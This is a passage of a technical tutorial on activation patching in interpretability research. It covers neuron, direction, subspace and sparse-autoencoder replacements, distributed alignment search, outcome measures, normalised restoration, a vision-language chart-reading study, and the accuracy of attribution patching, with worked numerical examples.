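| Subspace spanned by the columns of P | h0 + PPᵀ(h1 − h0) |
| Dictionary element *i* with direction d | h0 + (f(h1) − f(h0))d, where f is the element's coefficient |

Replacing the **whole vector** requires the fewest assumptions. It involves no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every finer replacement at the same place against it. But it can't separate two facts stored in the same vector, such as a city's country and its language.

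Replacing the output of one attention head or MLP shows which part of the network contributed the information. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) replaces MLP and attention outputs at one layer and position, and measures how the probabilities of the two prompts' results change. Some of its prompt pairs differ in their numbers and others only in the operator, so the study can compare which components respond to the numbers and which to the operator.

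**Neuron.** Neurons are the network's own coordinates, so nobody has to choose or train anything. The formula in the table treats a neuron as one number in the residual vector. Editing a neuron inside an MLP changes the residual stream by the change in the neuron's value times its output weights. However, many neurons are polysemantic, and one concept may involve many neurons.

**Direction.** Replacing the value along a direction changes a particular combination of neurons and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Let h0 = (1, 2), h1 = (3, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The calculation is:

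- v·h0 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2
- v·h1 = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
- new state = (1, 2) + (5.8 − 2.2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.16, 4.88)

The new state has the treatment's value along v, since 0.6 × 3.16 + 0.8 × 4.88 = 5.8. It still has the baseline's value of 0.4 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). The first neuron's new value, 3.16, is larger than its value on either input, so a correct replacement along a direction can give individual neurons values that neither run produced.

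The vector v must have length 1. With v = (3, 4), which points the same way but is five times as long, the formula would move the state 25 times too far.

**Subspace.** A concept may need more than one dimension. The columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1, and PPᵀ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the space they span. The formula is the same as the one for a direction when P has one column, and it replaces the whole vector when P has as many columns as the vector has dimensions.

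Researchers can find directions without running interventions. For example, they can subtract the average activation on one class of inputs from the average on another, or take the direction that a linear probe uses. However, the network may not use directions found this way.

### Sparse autoencoder elements

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many dictionary elements as the activation has dimensions. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients, so most coefficients are zero on any given input. The decomposition is

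h = f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + b + ε(h),

where each d is an element's direction (its decoder vector), each f is the element's coefficient on this input, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

We replace one element by changing its coefficient from the baseline value to the treatment value and leaving the other terms, including the error, unchanged. Suppose an element has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its coefficient is 2 on the baseline and 5 on the treatment. With h0 = (1, 2), the new state is (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). This differs from the (3.16, 4.88) above for the same direction because the SAE computes coefficients with its trained encoder rather than by projecting onto the direction.

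Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction is imperfect. If the SAE reconstructs h0 as (1.2, 1.9), inserting the reconstruction changes the network's state before the researcher has changed any feature. Marks and colleagues found that errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. They treat each error as another node in the network's computation graph so they can measure its effect too.

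Marks and colleagues tested the approach on subject–verb agreement. One example pairs "The teacher" with "The teachers" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are". They ranked SAE elements by approximate indirect effect, kept the strongest, and set everything else to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. They warn that this comparison is unfair because a single error node contains as much information as a whole vector. Performance dropped severely when they removed the error nodes from the residual stream. But crowdworkers rated the SAE elements as much easier to interpret than neurons, and that result doesn't depend on the error nodes.

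Most researchers rank SAE elements by how closely their coefficients vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then edit the highest-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that these rankings may not match the effects of the edits. Two networks can behave identically on all the activations that ordinary prompts produce and still respond differently when an edit moves an activation in a direction that those prompts never move it. A high correlation is therefore a reason to test an element's causal effect by replacing its coefficient.

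### Comparing the network with an algorithm

A large effect shows that a feature matters, but not what it represents. To find that out, the researcher needs a hypothesis that predicts the specific output each replacement should give. Geiger and colleagues developed the theory of causal abstraction for this purpose. It compares the network with a simpler causal model, such as an algorithm whose variables a person can understand. An alignment specifies which features correspond to each variable and how to translate their values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on the aligned features has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm's variables.

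*MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark from 2025, illustrates this with two-digit addition. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if needed, and adds the carry to the tens digits. The baseline is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The treatment is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but use the carry from 30 + 47, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the output is 32. We then run the network on 17 + 25, but give the feature thought to store the carry the value it has on 30 + 47. If the network also outputs 32, this supports the hypothesis.

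Few networks match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching replacements. Here are four pairs with invented network outputs:

| Baseline | Treatment | Treatment's carry | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
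| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 | 32 | yes |
| 17 + 25 | 38 + 46 | 1 | 42 | 42 | yes |
| 21 + 34 | 38 + 46 | 1 | 65 | 55 | no |
| 21 + 34 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 55 | 55 | yes |

The IIA is 3/4, or 75%. However, the replacement should change the answer in only two of the four pairs, and it does so correctly in one. A feature with no effect on the network would leave the answers at 42 and 55 and score 50%. *PLOT* (2026) therefore runs separate tests on pairs that change the variable and pairs that leave it fixed. In this example, the two scores are 50% and 100%.

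The unchanged pairs are still needed to detect replacements that transfer too much. A replacement that copied everything about the treatment would make the network output 77 or 84, and the IIA would be zero.

### Learning the subspace

The feature that stores a variable may not line up with any neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* demonstrates this with the two-unit network from the opening section, which computes whether both of its inputs are true. The hidden units don't store one input each. Their values are −0.34 and 0.94 on the baseline [0, 1], and 0.60 and 1.28 on the treatment [1, 1]. If the first unit stored the first input, replacing its baseline value with its treatment value would make the output true. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as false.

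The network stores its inputs separately, along directions that lie at 20 degrees to the units. The first input is stored along v = (0.94, 0.34). The value along v is 0 on the baseline and 1 on the treatment, so the formula for a direction gives (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The output is then 0.08, which counts as true, as the hypothesis predicts. A researcher who tested only single neurons would have wrongly rejected the hypothesis.

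In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the same paper introduced, learns it:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a location in the network, and the number of dimensions to use.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activation space.
3. For a pair of inputs, use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after the variable takes its value from the treatment.
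4. Rotate both activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the treatment to the baseline, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the expected output more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that DAS is activation patching in a different coordinate system. If the rotation changes nothing, DAS reduces to replacing neurons. The original version requires a separate search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which avoids this search by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate.

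The first test used a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100%. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, and the closest neuron-aligned version of the DAS solution reached 73%. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

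The second test used BERT on the entailment task that Geiger, Richardson and Potts had studied in 2020. DAS reached 100% IIA for the relation between the two changed words, such as "elms" and "trees". But when the researchers searched inside the subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. BERT was apparently storing the two words instead of the relation between them. The same search on the equality network scored close to chance, so that network does seem to compute the relation. Even when IIA is perfect, then, a network may have only stored the information needed to compute a variable, without yet computing it.

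Training with DAS can also find structure that the network didn't learn. In networks with random weights, which perform the equality task at chance, DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small. It could when they were far larger than the input, because there were more random mechanisms to search through.

DAS can produce a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, its median score is two to three times as high. The earlier states (1, 2) and (3, 5) show how this can happen if the output is the second number minus the first. Replacing the whole vector (1, 2) with (3, 5) raises the output from 1 to 2. Replacing only the second number raises it to 4, because the first number stays at 1 instead of rising and offsetting part of the increase.

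Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual DAS objective favours such parts because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the total effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Comparing a learned subspace with the whole vector at the same place is an easy way to notice this problem. The later section on misleading replacements covers subspaces whose effects come from pathways the network doesn't normally use.

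### How the units compare

*MIB* compares several kinds of feature on the same tasks. For neurons, SAE elements and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), it learns a mask that selects which ones to replace. DAS learns the directions themselves. The whole vector needs no selection. These are the IIA scores for Llama-3.1 8B in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

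| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE elements | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Multiple choice: position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
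| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average for every variable in the table, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the hypothesised algorithm to construct its features. More surprisingly, SAE elements do no better than plain neurons. This result applies to publicly available SAEs and to variables that the researchers had already specified. It doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues' finding that people can interpret SAE elements more easily, and it doesn't show how well SAEs reveal mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

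For the answer letter, almost every method succeeds at its best layer, which suggests that in some layers the letter is the only relevant information at that position. The city tasks come from RAVEL, a benchmark in which several facts share the same vector. About half of the prompts ask about the replaced fact, and the others ask about a different fact, so their answers should stay the same. Replacing the whole vector changes every fact at once and scores about 50%, roughly the same as a replacement that changed nothing.

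No method finds the carry reliably. Scores for Gemma-2 2B average 29–33%, which is chance level, and those for Llama are only slightly encouraging. The benchmark paper suggests that the models may not use a carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

Researchers tried to improve on these results in a shared task later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes two extensions of DAS, both from one team, that apply non-linear functions to the activations during training. The simpler one raised Llama's average scores to 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, gains of 9 to 12 points over DAS. On the carry, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The organisers caution that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves rather than find it in the model.

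Methods that don't use the hypothesised algorithm to build their features have improved too. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations in terms of local regions, each with its own directions. On the benchmark's validation data, its features beat principal components and SAE elements by 3 to 16 points on the city tasks, and beat neurons in five of six cases.

It is less clear how much an SAE's training contributes to such scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and tested them on RAVEL, using a score that averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. One type of fully trained SAE scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the partly random versions were competitive. A large enough set of random directions may contain some that work, so a good score doesn't prove that the SAE has learned the model's own features.

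A comparison should include random directions and give each method the same number of dimensions, since a larger subspace can carry more information. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does both when it compares its learned subspaces with DAS. Most of its scores come from a single training run. At the one location where the experiment ran three times, the results varied by ±0.9 points, which is about the effect of changing the outcome on one test pair.

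## Turning the runs into an estimate

The effects defined earlier are differences between single numbers, so the researcher needs an outcome measure Y that reduces the model's output to one number. The researcher also needs a way to combine results from many pairs of prompts. When there are too many features to replace one at a time, the researcher can use gradients to approximate their effects.

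### Choosing the outcome measure

Suppose a model can answer only "Paris" or "Rome", and replacing a feature raises the logit difference in favour of "Paris" by 2. The change in the other common measures depends on where the logit difference started:

| Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | Rise in log-probability of "Paris" | KL divergence, before to after | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
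| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.98 | 0.01 | stays "Rome" |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.46 | changes to "Paris" |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.02 | stays "Paris" |

The replacement changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row. The probability changes by 46 percentage points in the middle row but by less than 2 in the others. In the last row, the probability is already close to 100% and can barely rise, so a researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the feature hardly matters. The log-probability shows the effect in the first row but saturates in the last. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it changes only in the middle row.

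Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures give conflicting results. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly a linear function of the final stream. A component that adds 2 to the logit difference therefore gets about the same credit whatever the other components contribute. The logit difference also stays the same when a component raises both answers' logits equally, as one that raises the logits of all city names by the same amount would if both answers were cities.

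The main weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise when a replacement merely damages the model. Suppose the baseline run gives "Rome" a probability of 90% and "Paris" 1%, so the logit difference is −4.5. If a replacement damages the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary become equally likely, the difference rises to 0. The probability of "Paris" has then fallen from 1% to 0.002%, even though the rise looks like a large step towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's own log-probability to catch such cases.

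They consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis but too coarse for exploration, because a component can matter without changing the top answer. KL divergence suits questions about the model's whole output. Any departure from the original output counts as an error, so a proposed circuit can't score better than the full model by leaving out heads that lower performance. But KL divergence also picks up changes unrelated to the task. All these measures take little computation once the run is finished, and agreement between several is stronger evidence than any one alone.

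This advice dates from 2024, and Tanyel and Ayvaz still describe recovery of the logit difference as standard practice in 2026. But researchers increasingly study answers longer than one token. If a model splits numbers into digits, "35" and "30" start with the same token, so comparing first tokens can't distinguish them. The solution is to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, each given the tokens before it, and subtract one total from the other. For one-token answers, this equals the logit difference.

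### Normalised restoration

A logit difference of 3 may be large for one pair of prompts and small for another. To make pairs comparable, researchers divide the effect of the replacement by the total effect:

R = [Y(0, M1) − Y(0, M0)] / [Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M0)]

This normalised restoration, R, is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect. Suppose the logit difference for "Paris" over "Rome" is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If replacing a vector in the Colosseum run raises the difference to 3.5, R is 7.5 / 10 = 0.75.

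R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is not a true share. If the replacement raises the logit difference to 8, R is 1.2. As with learned subspaces, this can happen when the rest of the network has the opposite effect. If the replacement lowers the difference to −5, R is −0.1, which means the feature's treatment value favours "Rome" in this context. Limiting R to values between 0 and 1 would hide both cases.

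A high score can also be trivial. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses the same ratio to study prefixes to logic problems that are trained to change a model's answers. It copies activations from the run without the prefix into the run with it and measures how much of the change in the answer disappears. The study leaves out the model's final block because replacing the last token's vector there is nearly the same as copying the answer from the other run.

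The ratio stops being useful when the total effect is close to zero. If the outputs of the two ordinary runs differ by only 0.1 and a replacement changes the output by 0.5, R is 5. The name-order swap described earlier could cause this problem because it leaves the right answer unchanged but could still give a feature a large indirect effect. For such pairs, it is better to report the effect in its original units.

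### A current example: reading bar charts

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) applies these measures to two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B. The models had to read the exact value of a named bar in a synthetic chart. Both correctly answered about 97% of the 5,932 questions, which covered 500 charts.

For each question, Niu and colleagues made altered versions that changed one thing, such as the height of the bar, the scale of the axis or the colours in the legend. They kept pairs on which both models answered both versions correctly and the two answers differed, then selected 500 pairs for each type of change. A model that gets both versions right normally ranks a different answer higher in each, so this filter helps keep the total effect, which is the ratio's denominator, away from zero. They also checked that no denominator was smaller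 than one millionth, but that check alone would allow very large ratios.

The outcome was the log-probability of the full original answer minus that of the full altered answer. The altered chart was the baseline and the original was the treatment, so R, which the researchers didn't clip, measures how far a replacement moves the model back towards the original answer.

Both models convert an image into a grid of vectors, which the language model then processes alongside the words of the question. Niu and colleagues replaced the vectors for chosen regions of the chart, either as they entered the language model or at one of its later layers. In one experiment, the bar's height changed by one tick of the axis. They compared the area around the top, where the two charts differ, with the body of the bar, where they look the same:

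| Model | R, changed top | R, unchanged body | Average gap (95% interval) | Questions on which the top had the higher R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.783 | 0.328 | 0.455 (0.430 to 0.478) | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, regions enlarged | 0.912 | 0.420 | 0.492 (0.470 to 0.513) | 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.936 | 0.490 | 0.445 (0.420 to 0.471) | 95.6% |

Region size doesn't explain the gap, because in Qwen the changed top covered fewer vectors than the body (on average, about 22 versus about 53). But the body's score is well above zero even though its pixels are the same in both charts. Some vectors at the boundary cover part of both regions, and the image encoder may spread information about the top to neighbouring positions. The experiment shows that the model's information about height is concentrated in the top, but not that it is confined there.

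The layer-by-layer results show in which layers the information is still needed at its original position. Replacing the legend's vectors stopped having much effect at an earlier layer than replacing those for the bar or the axis. By the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the series name in the question had a substantial effect instead. To test whether the two effects were connected, Niu and colleagues restored the legend's vectors in an early layer, then reset the vectors at the series name to their altered values in a later one. R fell from 0.967 to 0.541 in Qwen and from 0.910 to 0.701 in InternVL. Resetting the vectors at the category name instead lowered R by only 0.035 in Qwen and 0.001 in InternVL. Much of the legend's effect therefore seems to depend on the vectors at the series name, especially in Qwen.

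The models could also combine a bar height from one chart with an axis scale from another. After both replacements, Qwen ranked the value implied by the combination above three alternatives in 90.8% of cases, and InternVL did so in 99.6%. All these results come from charts with a fixed layout that both models could already read, so they don't explain why models misread charts or how they handle less regular ones.

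### Averaging over prompts

Effects with opposite signs can cancel when averaged. Suppose an attention head raises the logit difference by 2 when the right name comes first and lowers it by 2 when that name comes second. Over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, its average effect is 0, although it affects every prompt. Averaging absolute values gives 2, which shows that the head has an effect, but this loses the effect's direction and turns random noise into a positive score. A feature whose effect is randomly +0.1 or −0.1 would score 0.1 instead of about 0. If the researcher suspects the sign depends on something like word order, averaging each group separately is more informative.

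Ratios cause a different problem, because one small denominator can dominate an average. For example, if the total effect is 10 in nine out of ten prompt pairs and the replacement produces an effect of 5 in each, R is 0.5 for those nine. If the total effect in the tenth pair is 0.1 and the replacement produces 0.5, R is 5 for that pair.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the ratios | (9 × 0.5 + 5) / 10 | 0.95 |
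| Median of the ratios | the middle values are both 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the means | 4.55 / 9.01 | 0.505 |

The mean is close to full restoration, although nine of the ten pairs show half. The median and the ratio of the means are less sensitive to the tenth pair. Real data can also show a gap between the mean and the median, though a smaller one. For each question in Qwen, Niu and colleagues divided the changed top's restoration by the whole bar's. The mean of these ratios was 0.857 and the median was 0.944.

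The average also needs a confidence interval, which is usually computed with the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all, and then recomputes the average. After repeating this thousands of times, the researcher reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. Niu and colleagues used 5,000 resamples for the intervals in the table above.

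The bootstrap treats the pairs as independent, but several questions may come from the same chart, or several prompts from the same template. Resampling whole charts or templates accounts for this. When Niu and colleagues resampled whole charts, the first interval in the table changed only from 0.430–0.478 to 0.431–0.478. Choosing the layer with the strongest effect and reporting that effect on the same data would make the estimate too high. For the legend experiment, Niu and colleagues chose the layers using 100 questions and measured the effects on 400 others from different charts.

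### How stable are the results?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much results change across prompts and settings. They scored the connections between components, called edges, and built circuits from the highest-scoring ones.

They first computed exact effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a common gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An average over many prompts can still be reliable. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But choosing which edges belong in the circuit requires a cut-off score, and small errors can move many edges with similar scores across it.

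The circuits varied considerably. Méloux and colleagues compared them using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges score 14 / 26 = 0.54. Circuits from bootstrap samples of the same data scored 0.561 on average across three small models and three tasks. Many of these circuits also failed to reproduce the behaviour under study, giving a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average.

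The evidence is therefore stronger where the circuits worked better. On the task of continuing a year with a later one, two settings produced circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that disagreed with the model on only 19% and 20% of inputs. One circuit had 28 edges and the other 10, and they shared about 3. Two researchers could each have reported one of these circuits and reached different conclusions about the mechanism, and the error rates would give little reason to prefer either circuit.

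Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their results concern edges and circuits, so rankings of whole components may be more stable, but those rankings can still depend heavily on the design of the experiment. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one name mover head ranks first by pure indirect effect but twelfth by total indirect effect.

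Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose checks that an outside reviewer could apply to a study. Several of them apply directly to replacement experiments:

- Alter the prompts in several ways and report how the results change.
- Repeat the analysis on a null baseline, such as a network with random weights or data with scrambled labels, and confirm that the result weakens.
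- Use random or complete samples of the data instead of chosen examples, and report the cases where the explanation fails.
- Test the explanation on new kinds of input.

The position paper also warns that switching from logits to probabilities can change which components look most important. It describes its guidelines as high-level starting points, not as proof that a study is sound. The chart study was careful but satisfied only some of the checks. It used control regions and chose layers using separate questions, but it excluded every pair on which a model had failed.

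### Attribution patching

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron values on a 1,024-token prompt. Testing each one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching, which they credit to Neel Nanda, estimates all these effects at once. A backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. The derivative measures how fast the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the replacement gives the estimate:

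effect ≈ (M1 − M0) · ∂Y/∂m

For example, if M1 − M0 is (2, −1) and the derivatives are (0.5, 0.3), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. Estimating the effects of all features takes only three passes: one forward pass on each input to obtain M0 and M1, and one backward pass. Derivatives from the baseline run are used to estimate the pure indirect effect, and derivatives from the treatment run are used to estimate the total indirect effect.

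The estimate is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate throughout the replacement. In the earlier network y = ReLU(m + b − 1), the input to the ReLU is −1 in the baseline run, so a small change in m leaves the output at 0 and the derivative is 0. Attribution patching therefore gives an estimate of 2 × 0 = 0, but the exact pure indirect effect is 1.

We can correct this by averaging the derivative along the path from M0 to M1, a method called integrated gradients. With b fixed at 0, the derivative is 0 when m is below 1 and 1 when m is above 1. Its average between m = 0 and m = 2 is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in m gives an estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the exact effect. In practice, researchers compute the derivative at a limited number of points. Four points at m = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 also give the exact answer here, but a more complicated function may need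 many more.

The drawback is the amount of computation, because each feature needs its own path. EAP-IG, the variant that Méloux and colleagues used, needs less because it scores every edge from the same path. One version moves the whole input gradually from baseline to treatment. In the ReLU network, *x* then rises from 0 to 1, so m = 2*x* and b = *x* change together. The sum 3*x* − 1 is positive for two thirds of the path, so the estimate for the feature is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. This lies between the pure indirect effect of 1 and the total indirect effect of 2. EAP-IG is therefore likely to differ somewhat from exact replacements, even if the calculation uses many steps.

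### When the gradient misses an effect

Kramár and colleagues usually follow attribution patching with exact replacements of the highest-scoring features. This removes false positives, whose estimates are too high, but can't recover an important feature that scored too low to be selected. The team identified two common causes of such misses.

**Saturated attention.** An attention head turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which is almost flat when a weight is near 0 or 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. At a score of −8, the weight is 0.0003 and the derivative is about the same. If a replacement raises the score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will rise by about 0.003, but it rises to 0.88.

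A feature may affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, which is 90% too low.

AtP\* is a modified version of attribution patching. To deal with saturation, it recalculates the attention weights exactly after each change to the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, then averages the absolute values of the results.

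"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" compared methods by how much computation they needed to find and verify the most important features in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching was more efficient than the alternatives that didn't use gradients, and AtP\* missed fewer features. Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated text fragments. The paper also introduced a check for features that AtP\* still misses, which replaces random subsets of the low-scoring features together. If one of those features had a large effect, the subsets that contain it should have a different average effect from those that don't. The check gives a statistical upper limit on what the method missed.

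#### Measured errors

Gradient scores can rank effects well and still estimate their sizes poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced attribution patching for edges. In its own comparison, the gradient scores were on average about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of their variance.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error across 14 combinations of model and task. They report the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They compared the plain gradient with integrated gradients along each head's own path and with a correction that also uses the second derivative, which measures how the gradient changes. The correction can cover the whole replacement in one step or split it into five.

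| Model and task | Plain gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
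| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases and doubled it in the other, Pythia-410M on the indirect object task. In that case, the replacement is too large for derivatives at the starting point to predict its effect. The correction would also fail in the ReLU network, where the second derivative at the baseline is also zero.

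The factual recall results are harder to explain. Integrated gradients should reach the exact effect with enough points on the path, so an error of 40% with ten points is surprisingly large. These prompts replaced one token with a random one, which may cause larger and less regular changes than swapping two names.

Gradient estimates can have large errors for individual heads and still identify most of the heads that matter. On GPT-2's indirect object task, the plain gradient found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects. The head it missed, a duplicate token head, ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by gradient. Zhang and Wang's warning score, which compares the second-derivative term with the first estimate, flagged this head as unreliable. In Pythia-410M, the score flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

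Averaging over more prompts won't necessarily remove these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that a component's error often has the same sign on every prompt of a task, so it remains in the average. Errors on a single prompt also tend to share a sign across components. The paper's method measures a small representative sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

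On Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the correction from the largest estimates alone increased the error in eight of nine settings. A related correction for averages over many prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in one of them.

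Another shortcut takes even less computation. It measures how far each component's output points directly towards the answer, without replacing anything or computing a gradient. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared this shortcut with exact replacements in two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so the shortcut did not show which components mattered. Like the logit lens, it leaves out what later layers compute from the component's output.

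Researchers often use the gradient to narrow the search and exact replacements to measure the result. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first used EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, to narrow the search to layers 21 to 35. Exact replacements on 71 pairs of prompts then showed that four components in those layers accounted for most of the effect, with the attention output of layer 24 ranked first in both directions of replacement. When the components are as large as a whole layer's attention or MLP output and the prompts are short, there are few enough replacements to run them all, so a gradient approximation offers no benefit, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

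## Measuring the effect along one path

When a researcher replaces a feature's value, some of the effect reaches the output directly and some passes through later components that respond to the new value. These two parts can have opposite signs. To separate them, the researcher has to control which later components receive the new value.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

The direct effects defined earlier belong to the input and bypass the feature. Many interpretability papers instead mean the direct effect of the feature itself, which reaches the output without passing through later components. We can measure the feature's direct effect in four steps:

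1. Run the network normally and store the value of every later component.
2. Run it again with the new value written into the feature.
3. Hold each later component at its stored value.
4. Read the output and subtract the original output.

Suppose a feature *m* feeds a later component *c* = −*m*, and the output is *y* = 2*m* + *c*. Changing *m* from 0 to 1 gives these results:

| Run | *m* | *c* | *y* | Effect |
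| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| New *m*, *c* recomputed | 1 | −1 | 1 | total: 1 |
| New *m*, *c* held | 1 | 0 | 2 | direct: 2 |
| Old *m*, *c* at its new value | 0 | −1 | −1 | through *c*: −1 |

The direct effect is twice the total effect because the effect through *c* cancels half of it. The direct effect and the effect through *c* add up exactly to the total effect because this network is linear.

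Now suppose an input *x* sets *m* = *x* and also adds 3*x* to the output by a separate route. When *x* goes from 0 to 1, the input's direct effect is 3 and its indirect effect through *m* is 1. The feature's direct effect is still 2, and it is part of the input's indirect effect.

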